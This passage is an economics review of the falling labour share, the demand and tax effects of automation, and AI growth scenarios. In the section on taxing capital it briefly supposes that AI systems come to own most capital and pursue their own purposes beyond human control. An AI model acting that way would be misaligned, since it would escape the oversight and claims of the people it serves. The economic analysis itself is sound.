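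Globalisation could also lower labour's share within an industry. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin point to firms that import labour-intensive parts, so that the work left at home uses more capital per worker. This fits American manufacturing, but if work had only moved abroad, labour's share should have risen in the countries that gained the work. The worldwide decline that Karabarbounis and Neiman found is therefore hard to explain this way.

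The timing does not fit well with weaker unions being the main cause of the fall in the labour share. Private-sector union membership fell from about 17% in 1983 to 9% in 2000, while the labour share barely moved. Membership then fell to about 6% by 2024, while the labour share dropped. Weaker unions may have had a delayed effect, or may have mattered most in combination with dominant employers. They also more directly affect how pay is divided among workers, which the labour share does not measure.

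Rognlie's own explanation, housing, resembles the Malthusian model. The supply of land in desirable places is hard to expand and building has become more expensive, so the amount of housing has grown slowly, and rents have risen more than enough to offset that slow growth. Owners of a scarce input collected part of the gains from growth even though labour was also scarce.

Economists have not agreed on how to divide the decline among these causes. In the estimates above, cheaper capital accounts for half of it, the treatment of the self-employed for a third and tax changes for another third, which adds up to more than the whole decline. The estimates cover different countries, sectors and years, and the causes can overlap.

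### A falling share while labour is still scarce

Most of these explanations do not require labour to have become replaceable. If American firms raised their prices by 17% relative to their costs and changed nothing else, labour's share would fall from its 1990s average of 61.7% to 52.7%. Every job would still need a person, but the firms' owners would receive extra profit because customers had few alternatives. Reclassifying a doctor's salary as profit lowers labour's measured share without even changing who receives the money.

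Lawrence's explanation depends on labour remaining necessary, because it treats workers and machines as complements. Labour was plentiful in pre-industrial England, yet its share of income may have been as high as 68%. The level of the share is therefore a poor measure of labour scarcity, whether the share is high or low.

A better test is whether firms can expand without more human work and whether average pay stops responding when they do. Since late 2019, output in US nonfarm business has grown by 2.7% a year and hours of work by 0.4%. Productivity has therefore grown by 2.3% a year, almost the same as the average since 1947. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after consumer price inflation, lagging productivity, which rose by 2.4%. There is no sign yet of output growing independently of human hours.

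Returns on capital are harder to interpret. Phillips quotes a JPMorgan analysis which finds that returns in US companies outside finance have been unusually high since the pandemic. Market power, a shortage of capital or machines that replace workers could each cause this, but only the last would mean that labour had become less scarce.

### What past elasticities can tell a forecaster

The elasticity of substitution should help to separate these explanations, because cheaper machines lower labour's share only if the elasticity is above one. Sebastian Gechert, Tomas Havranek, Zuzana Irsova and Dominika Kolcunova collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies for a 2022 article, and the average was 0.9. They found that researchers were more likely to publish larger estimates. Estimates were also higher in studies that compared countries and in studies that ignored how firms choose their amount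 of capital. Correcting for all three lowered the average to about 0.3.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differ enough to change whether a forecast has labour's share of income rising or falling. If labour starts with 60% of income and the cost of capital falls by 10% relative to wages, labour's share rises to about 62% with an elasticity of 0.3, but falls to just over 59% with an elasticity of 1.25, roughly what Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated. Even with the higher elasticity, the relative cost of capital would have to fall by 77% to explain the whole decline in the US labour share since the 1990s.

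Depreciation makes it harder still for capital accumulation to raise capital's share of the income that people can actually spend. Rognlie distinguishes the usual gross elasticity from a net one, calculated after depreciation. The two are related by

net elasticity = gross elasticity × (capital's net share / capital's gross share)

If capital receives 40% of gross income and depreciation takes 17%, capital's net share is 23/83, or about 28%. The gross elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would then have to exceed 1.44 for extra saving to raise capital's net share. Rognlie considers this improbable for the economies he studied. AI hardware loses value quickly, which would widen the gap between the gross and net elasticities.

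All of these numbers are based on machines that do parts of jobs, so they are not evidence of how firms would respond to a machine that could do a whole job. An economy's measured elasticity can be low simply because machines cannot do most of its tasks.

The elasticity therefore depends partly on technology, and AI may change it. A forecaster can reasonably use 0.3 or 0.9 for AI that makes existing tools cheaper. For AI that takes over tasks no machine could do before, it is more useful to know how much those tasks cost to automate and how many remain.

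### AI's effect on pay and jobs so far

The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the decline in the labour share. DiSalvo and York find that the largest recent jump in capital's share of net income came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools. Interviewed for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the record low mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. The New York Fed economists see the post-pandemic fall as a continuation of earlier patterns.

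The latest figures on labour's share of US national income are less reassuring, though they do not show that AI caused the decline. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr notes that the decline has been particularly steep over the past year and that a downward trend remains after measurement adjustments. In the second quarter of 2026 the share fell by almost one point. Productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.4% that quarter, so a leap in automation cannot explain the drop. Higher oil prices had pushed up inflation, and Daco estimates that real pay was flat or fell slightly.

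The third quarter looks more like automation, with productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9% and no increase in hours. But BLS's preliminary estimate of that growth was 3.6%, and quarterly figures vary a lot. The 2.4% rise over the year is a more reliable guide and is close to normal. Some researchers think AI is already holding down pay, as Phillips mentions. The national totals neither confirm this nor rule it out, because changes in energy prices, interest rates and profits would hide a small effect.

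Barr sees relatively little displacement of workers so far, and some evidence that AI is adding jobs. He also sees signs that it may be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, Reuters reports. Findings published in 2026 differ on how far this has gone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen find that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% lower than among their peers, but they find no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

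The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two, since a weak job market usually hurts new entrants first. But a real effect on beginners would be hard to see in national accounts. If young workers in the most exposed jobs earned 1% of all pay, losing 19% of those jobs would reduce total pay by about 0.2% and the labour share by about 0.1 percentage points. Firms can also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff, so data on hiring and pay by age and occupation should show replacement earlier than the labour share does.

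## Whether spending and tax revenue depend on wages

People who worry about automation often ask who will buy what the machines make. The question combines two claims. History strongly supports one of them, that the mix of goods people buy depends on who receives the income. The other is that total spending depends on wages, so an economy without wages would have plenty of goods and few customers. That claim holds only under special conditions, and mostly in the short run.

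Even if US employees paid no tax and saved nothing, their wages today would cover only about 63% of household consumption. This follows from Korinek and Lockwood's estimate that consumption is about two-thirds of income and CBO's estimate that wages and salaries are about 42% of GDP. Employer benefits, self-employment, government transfers, profits, rent and borrowing cover the rest of consumption. Many of the transfers depend on wages indirectly, because taxes on pay finance them.

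### An island with no customers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages, while each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. Then machines take over the coconut picking too. The workers no longer earn wages, so the only demand left is the owners' 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but the owners have no reason to produce more than they eat.

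The workers in the parable go hungry only if they lose access to the sea, the trees or the equipment as well as their jobs. They still want food and know how to fish. If the owners have no use for the old nets and ladders, they lose nothing by renting them out cheaply, and the workers could feed one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. Who controls the land therefore matters to the workers as much as who has a job.

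Imas turns the parable into a model in which households buy a baseline amount and then spend part of each extra dollar of income. If firms produce only what consumers buy, then

output = baseline consumption / (1 − fraction of extra income spent)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, average spending from an extra dollar is 62 cents, so baseline consumption of 38 supports output of 38/0.38, or 100. Suppose AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Average spending from an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

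Output shrinks in this model whenever the loss of workers' spending outweighs the rise in baseline consumption. Imas thinks this is unlikely in practice because he expects the labour share to fall more gradually, people to find new things to want, and governments to step in before GDP starts falling. He still expects weak demand to hold growth below the most optimistic forecasts.

His conclusion is reasonable, but his numbers don't show that the labour share would have to collapse. With baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 once the labour share falls below 57%. By the same formula, the US decline from 61.7% in the 1990s to 52.7% would have cut output by about 15% if baseline consumption had stayed the same. Instead, the share has recently fallen while unemployment was low. Other spending must have made up the difference, and this version of the model leaves out the most obvious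 candidate, investment.

### What happens to the owners' savings

Total demand can hold up when owners save if somebody invests the money. Plentiful saving normally lowers interest rates, which makes investment cheaper. Imas adds this mechanism to the model, with investment starting at 15% of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, for instance because they are already near zero, firms expect weak sales and invest less. If they invest only 15% of what they sell, output settles at about 37.

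An investment rate above 50% would be extraordinary, since even China's peaked at a little under half of GDP in the early 2010s. But an economy that could replace nearly all its workers would also have unusual opportunities to invest. In the formula Y = AK + BL, the return on machines does not fall as they multiply, so owners can keep turning savings into more machines. Demand would therefore suffer a lasting collapse only if machines were good enough to replace workers but not worth building in larger numbers. That could happen if land, energy or permits were scarce, or if owners wanted neither more goods nor more wealth.

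In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) reaches the opposite result from a similar starting point. In his model, workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. AI shifts income to the owners, and their extra saving lowers the long-run interest rate, which lets the economy sustain a larger stock of capital. Workers' share of income falls, but their wages rise because firms also install more conventional equipment.

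The economy reaches this outcome only if a spell of excessive optimism gets enough capital built, because investors who price assets correctly keep it in its low-capital state. If the optimism fades too soon, the economy slides back. Interest rates rise during the boom and fall only later. Imas and Caballero agree that owners save more than workers, but disagree about whether investment can absorb the extra saving.

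Automation could also leave an economy with too little saving. Imas describes a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which young workers' savings fund the capital stock. As software becomes more durable, old code competes with new programmers, which lowers wages, so the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

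Edhan and Hellman ask when automation stops needing workers' savings. Suppose output is 100, owners save 30% of their income, workers save 10%, and continued automation requires investment of 15. If wages are 60% of output, owners save 12, so workers have to supply the other 3. If wages are 40% of output, owners save 18 and can fund all the investment themselves. Even if output then fell to 90, they would still save 16.2, which is enough. Automation may therefore reduce the need for workers' savings as well as their labour.

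### The 2028 scenario and its critics

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026) is the best-known case for a collapse in demand. It is an imagined memo from June 2028, which Citrini calls a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace white-collar staff with AI, the staff cut their spending, and companies that lose sales buy more AI to protect their profits. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and US share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

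AI spending keeps growing throughout Citrini's scenario because firms pay for it with money they save on wages. In one example, a company that had spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI comes to spend $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, but lower borrowing costs do not bring the jobs back. Federal revenue runs 12% below the Congressional Budget Office's projection as more people need support, and politicians argue over how to pay for that support.

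The market-making firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that profits do not disappear, because owners reinvest, distribute or spend them, or pay them in tax. In Citrini's example, the $30 million cut from payroll becomes $15 million of revenue for AI suppliers and $15 million of higher profits or lower prices. Citadel Securities also points out that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is a good answer to Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy. But this argument does not rule out the recession that eventually occurs in Citrini's scenario, because output and spending can fall together.

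According to Citadel Securities, a lasting slump would require rapid adoption, near-total replacement of workers, unlimited computing power, almost no new investment and no response from governments. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, adds that productivity gains lower prices, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. The one exception he sees is that if the people and firms that lose out are deep in debt, they may have to cut spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of such heavy debt, whereas Citrini's scenario relies on highly paid borrowers struggling with their mortgages and software companies defaulting on their loans. Data on household and company debt would help settle the dispute.

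| Account | Investment | Interest rates | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, with investment | Falls because firms expect weak sales | Cannot fall far enough | None in the model |
| Citrini Research | AI spending rises, but firms' total costs fall | Fall without restoring jobs | Arrive too slowly |
| Citadel Securities | Absorbs part of the higher profits | Play little part in the argument | Governments respond |
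| Caballero | Rises if the boom lasts long enough | Rise at first, then fall | None in the model |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some commentators answered Citadel by pointing to Engels' pause, a period of stagnant wages in early industrial Britain. That episode supports their worry about workers, but total demand did not collapse, because owners kept investing their profits.

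Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue more narrowly in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate too much because each one ignores the sales its layoffs cost the others. For example, in an industry of ten equal firms, a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who earns $100 with an AI system that does the same job for $30. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales, but the firm bears only $3.50 of that loss. If installing the system costs $50, the firm gains $16.50 and its nine rivals lose a total of $31.50. If all ten firms automate in this way, each is worse off than if none had.

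The loss shrinks if owners spend their profits in the same industry, and with these numbers it disappears once they spend half of their profits there. In the basic model, prices fall until customers buy everything, so each firm sells as much as before and customers get the same goods for less money. The argument is therefore stronger for profits than for real output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the harm it does to rival firms. They argue that a universal basic income would support spending but would not change each firm's incentive to automate.

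### How much people spend from wages, profits and wealth

Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Richard Blundell, Luigi Pistaferri and Ian Preston found in US data that a permanent 10% change in a household's income changed its spending on non-durable goods and services by about 6%. Spending from wealth looks much lower. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans spend 3.2 cents a year from each extra dollar of stock market wealth.

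If shares trade at 20 times profits, a lasting $1 rise in annual profits adds $20 to their value. At 3.2 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, shareholders would spend an extra 64 cents a year. That is much closer to the figure for workers than Imas's 20 cents is, though the calculation assumes that investors expect the profits to last and that a very large gain has the same effect per dollar as a small one.

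How much people spend when share prices rise depends on who owns the shares. In Sweden, Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found that the poorer half of households spent 23% of an unrealised gain on shares, while the wealthiest 30% spent about 3%. All groups spent dividends more readily than unrealised gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also ties spending to wealth, because households with little savings have to cut back when their pay falls. Much of the gap in how readily workers and owners spend may therefore come from how rich they are, and would narrow if more people owned capital.

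The share of consumption that comes from rich households is also disputed. Citrini Research says that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Moody's Analytics, which infers spending from data on income and saving, estimates their share at 49.7% for 2024, up from about 36% three decades earlier. The government's household spending survey implies a share closer to a quarter, though rich households probably under-report what they buy.

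Most of the top tenth earn salaries, so even the higher figure would not show that profits can replace wages. Citrini uses it to argue that layoffs among the highly paid would badly hurt sales. The figure does show that businesses can adapt to a market where a small group does much of the buying.

### Malthus, Ricardo and the spending of landlords

During the slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo argued about whether an economy could produce more than people would buy. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), Malthus pointed out that workers cannot buy everything they make, because employers hire them only if the product is worth more than their pay. If workers produce goods worth 100 and earn 60, somebody else has to buy the other 40. He thought capitalists preferred saving to spending, so an economy needed landlords, servants, officials and others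 who consumed without producing goods for sale.

Ricardo replied that saving is a form of spending, since a capitalist who saves uses the money to hire workers and buy equipment. He thought that people produce in order to buy and that their wants have no limit, so firms could make too much of one product but not too much of everything. He compared Malthus's unproductive consumers to a fire in a manufacturer's warehouse, which would use up just as many goods.

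Malthus was right that saving can exceed investment for a time, and Keynes later praised him for this. But Malthus had no good explanation of why the savings would stay unused, and over the next century British savers financed railways and factories without a permanent glut. In Malthus's terms, AI that cut the labour share to 5% would widen the gap between output and wages from 40% to 95% of output. Ricardo's answer would still hold if owners kept finding things to buy or build.

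Ricardo also argued that workers have a stake in what the rich buy, because it affects the demand for labour. In the chapter on machinery that he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he wrote that a landlord who keeps many servants, like a medieval baron, employs far more people than one who spends the same income on fine clothes, furniture and carriages.

Pre-industrial elites bought a great deal of labour. They paid for servants, armed followers, builders, churches and wars, as well as silver and fine cloth. The statistician Gregory King estimated in the 1690s that an English lord's household had about 40 members and roughly 200 times the income of a labouring family. Adam Smith described in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) how great landowners came to dismiss their followers and spend the money on luxuries such as diamond buckles. Those purchases still supported craftsmen and merchants, who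 were less dependent on any one landowner because they had other customers.

Demand in these societies held up despite extreme inequality, but landlords relied on workers for their way of life, so much of their spending became wages. If machines can cook, build houses and guard them, owners could spend as much without employing anyone. They might still want human servants for status, which raises the question about human-intrinsic goods again.

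### Oil-rich states

Some oil-rich countries already fund much of their household spending from oil rents. Oil supplies close to nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax. About four in five working citizens have public jobs, and salaries and subsidies absorb roughly four-fifths of the budget. Many of these jobs distribute oil income as pay, so household earnings can be high even where the economy does not need all the work, which a forecaster who watched only the labour share could miss.

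Alaska distributes some of its oil wealth as an equal annual payment to residents, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Lorenz Kueng found that recipients spent an average of 25% of the payment on non-durable goods and services within three months, and that high-income households spent more than half. The payment is small next to a high income, so we can't infer from this what rich people would do with much larger dividends. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment in the state.

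Sharing the rent is a political choice. Equatorial Guinea had one of the highest average incomes in Africa during its oil boom, yet a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the population in poverty. Kuwait's rulers had reasons to share, including a small citizen population and a wish for political support. If AI made a few owners very rich, high output would not by itself give other people an income.

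These countries are better evidence about households than about total demand, because they sell their oil to foreigners, most of whom live on wages, whereas the world as a whole has no outside buyers. The Gulf states also still need labour, though it is plentiful and often cheap there. Migrants make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work.

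When oil revenue falls, an oil state can turn to taxing consumption. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5% in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020 after oil prices dropped.

### Raising revenue when pay shrinks

Governments depend on wages more directly than shops do. According to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Roughly half of revenue therefore comes from taxes that fall mainly on pay. Taxes on consumption supply about another 30%, and workers pay much of that when they spend their wages.

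Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on pay can raise. Higher rates bring in more from each dollar but discourage work. In their model, with the capital stock held fixed, the maximum is

revenue as a share of output = λ / (1 + ελ)

where λ is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to after-tax pay. With ε at 0.5, the limits are:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
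|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

US taxes at all levels of government total about 25% of GDP. On these assumptions, taxes on pay alone could not raise that much at any tax rate if the labour share fell below about 29%.

The limit applies to revenue as a share of output, not to revenue in dollars. If output triples while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, total pay is unchanged, and so is the revenue from a given tax rate on pay. The government could still pay for its existing teachers and nurses if their wages had not risen. It would struggle if it also had to support people who had lost their jobs, or if voters expected benefits to grow as fast as output.

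While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on consumption taxes. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. Owners of capital pay it when they spend, and it doesn't make saving less attractive. Raising all current US revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5% on top of prices. Someone with $100,000 in savings could then buy only about $73,000 worth of goods, so retirees who had already paid income tax on their savings would lose heavily unless the government compensated them.

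The required tax rate also depends on the share of GDP that people consume. If that share fell from two-thirds to one-third because owners were reinvesting most of their income, the rate would have to rise from 37.5% to 75%. An investment boom could therefore prevent a collapse in demand but still leave the government short of money.

Land and other fixed inputs are attractive to tax because the tax cannot reduce their supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots and monopoly profits to the list. But land and natural resources account for at most 5% of income today, so taxing away all of that income would raise only a fifth of current US revenue. This tax base would be adequate only if AI made land or monopolies much more valuable.

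ITIF reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a tax on the use of AI models. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to final consumers. A household that pays for an AI tutor is consuming, but a hospital that uses the same model to plan operations is producing something the government can tax later. They would also avoid taxing robots and computing hardware at this stage, because such taxes discourage investment. Their model assumes competitive markets without the lost sales that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, so the two papers reach different conclusions about taxing automation.

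Public ownership could supply income without a new tax on profits. Imas favours a national fund that pays dividends to citizens, who could not sell their stakes. The fund would have to be very large. If capital received 80% of national income and the fund owned a quarter of all capital, it would collect 20% of national income, less than the US government raises now. The fund would also need money to buy the assets, which would cost more once investors expected AI to make them valuable.

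Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so they propose taxing the capital itself. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If a capital stock of 100 grew to 120 in a year after the AI's own spending, the government would take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to keep growing. The rate rises to 11% in one of their examples, where people are less willing to wait for consumption. The calculation assumes that a human government could still collect the tax from systems that ran most of the economy.

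## Simulations and surveys that let the regularities break

Revenue and wage forecasts usually assume a fixed labour share of income, so they cannot show what happens if that share falls. A few recent models instead calculate wages and the labour share along with growth. Researchers have also asked economists what they would expect if AI overtook people at most tasks, and the median answer is US growth of 3.3% a year by 2030. One simulation of full automation produces 18%. Much of the gap between these figures comes from assumptions that a forecaster can check.

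### A frontier that moves through the tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do each one. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. New occupations add no tasks to the list, because they combine the same ones in new ways. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain complexity, a limit that rises as computing power grows.

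The economy needs some of every task, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. While machines are plentiful, people work only above the frontier and earn more than machines do. As the frontier advances, owners have to spread the same machines over more tasks, and workers crowd into fewer. Eventually the human-only tasks have so many workers that an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine. With K machines and L workers, this happens when

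fraction of tasks machines can do = K / (K + L)

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 machines per worker, which puts the threshold at 82%. Labour therefore stops being scarce while 18% of tasks still need a person, however strongly the tasks complement one another. The table uses their starting values and keeps the number of machines fixed.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
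| 61%, the starting point | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Investment can reverse the fall in wages, because wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. If the number of machines per worker doubled by the time machines could do 70% of tasks, the wage would be 56% above its starting level instead of 17% below it.

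If some tasks always remain for people, wage growth depends on what fraction of them machines take over each year. With the same values, automating 1% of them a year raises wages by 2% a year in the long run. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks annually. Faster automation slows wage growth, and if the automation rate exceeds 18% a year, wages collapse to what a machine earns and stay there.

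Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so by the wage identity labour's share must fall towards zero. The paper gives the share's limit as one, which conflicts with its own growth rates.

### Four paths, including a collapse and recovery

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures that differ in how quickly the frontier passes through the tasks and whether it ever reaches the end.

| Scenario | Machines can do every task | Output growth | Wages |
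|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse after about year 14 |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never | Fast at first, eventually about 2% a year | Collapse early, start to recover around year 9 |

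In both AGI scenarios, the wage falls to about 64% below its starting level, then stays flat while output doubles roughly every four years.

In the fourth scenario, machines become able to do much of all work within a few years, but there is a long tail of tasks they still cannot do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse because there are not yet enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people keep doing those tasks and are paid only what it would cost to use a machine. The high return on machines attracts investment. By about year 9 there are enough machines to do all this work, people are needed only for the remaining tasks, and their wages rise again. A wage collapse would therefore not prove that labour had become permanently replaceable. A forecaster would also need to know whether there were still tasks that machines could not do.

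These simulations illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The AGI dates come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The 18% growth rate depends on the assumption that a machine yields output worth half its cost every year. If it yielded 30% of its cost, growth would be 8%.

Adding a fixed input such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages. If 10% of income goes to that input, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Automating research improves the outlook, because better technology raises what both people and machines earn. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two in one model, so the net effect is unclear.

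They also consider a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would have to start doing this around year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output that full automation could provide.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models a much shorter horizon. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI can take over some of their tasks. AI does not directly affect the other occupations, which include construction and cleaning. Displaced cognitive workers can move to these jobs, but finding one takes time.

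The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ in how fast AI improves and spreads. They have no probabilities attached. All the results in the table are for the start of 2030, and the percentage changes are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
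| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
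| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The fall in the labour share is easy to approximate. In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12% of all work (30% times 40%) and replaces the worker in three quarters of that, or 9%. New tasks for people offset a quarter of the loss, so labour loses about 6.8% of its work. The remaining human tasks become more expensive relative to the automated ones, which adds back about 2%, but capital also becomes more expensive, which subtracts about 1.5%. The labour share therefore falls by about 6%, from 60% to 56.4%, compared with 56.1% in the full model.

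Wages are much harder to predict because they depend on how readily investors supply more capital. In the main version, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply rose by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 30.1% higher than without AI. The labour share varies much less, from 41% to 49%.

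Slower wage adjustment also keeps pay higher but leaves more people unemployed. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would fall 42% below their path without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would end up 2.8% above that path, with 24% unemployed. A forecast of steady pay for office workers should therefore allow for more job losses among them.

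The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics. The 33.6% wage gain outside cognitive work depends on this omission, because capable robots would compete for those jobs. Lost pay also doesn't weaken demand in the model, so it cannot produce the slump that some commentators fear.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios let the labour share change, but they keep labour as the scarce input in the long run, which is the condition that made wages rise in the industrial era. In their model, as in Caselli and Manning's, capital eventually expands at an unchanged return. Labour's continued scarcity explains much of the contrast with Korinek and Suh, whose AGI scenarios continue until machines can do everything.

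### From computing power to output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that begins with investment in chips, data centres and research. The first part calculates how much computing power this investment provides, after allowing for better software. The second translates computing power into the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The third calculates output, some of which pays for more computing power. Users can change the assumptions, such as how much more computing power full automation needs than early automation.

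In *GATE*, labour gradually becomes a reproducible input as AI takes over tasks, and the economy moves towards growth through accumulation alone. The model can therefore help forecast growth and investment, but it is less useful for forecasts that depend on who earns the income. Its listed outputs include world output, consumption and investment, but not wages or the labour share. A single planner invests on behalf of one representative household, so the model cannot show some people losing wages while others collect profits.

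The planner also invests more in research than real firms would, since firms capture only part of the benefit. Users can correct for this, and they can also make the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. In that version, the possible paths are identical until some level off, so investors can't tell which one they are on until then. Real forecasters could face the same problem, since rapid automation of the first half of all tasks may provide little evidence about the last tenth.

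### What economists and the public expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14% probability and gave 47% to a moderate one, in which AI can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days.

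| Economists' median forecast | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Productivity growth a year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists also expect labour's share of income to fall, and more so if AI progresses faster. In the rapid scenario for 2050, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than GDP, which implies that total hours worked fall by about 0.5% a year. These medians come from separate questions, but together they suggest an economy that grows while using less human labour.

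Slow adoption could explain why economists expect so much less growth by 2030 than the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The survey told respondents what AI would be able to do, not how widely firms would use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people use AI for only 10% of the work it could affect. By their approximation, if AI had the abilities in the extreme scenario but that share were still 10% instead of 60%, the technology level would rise by about 2.4% instead of 14%.

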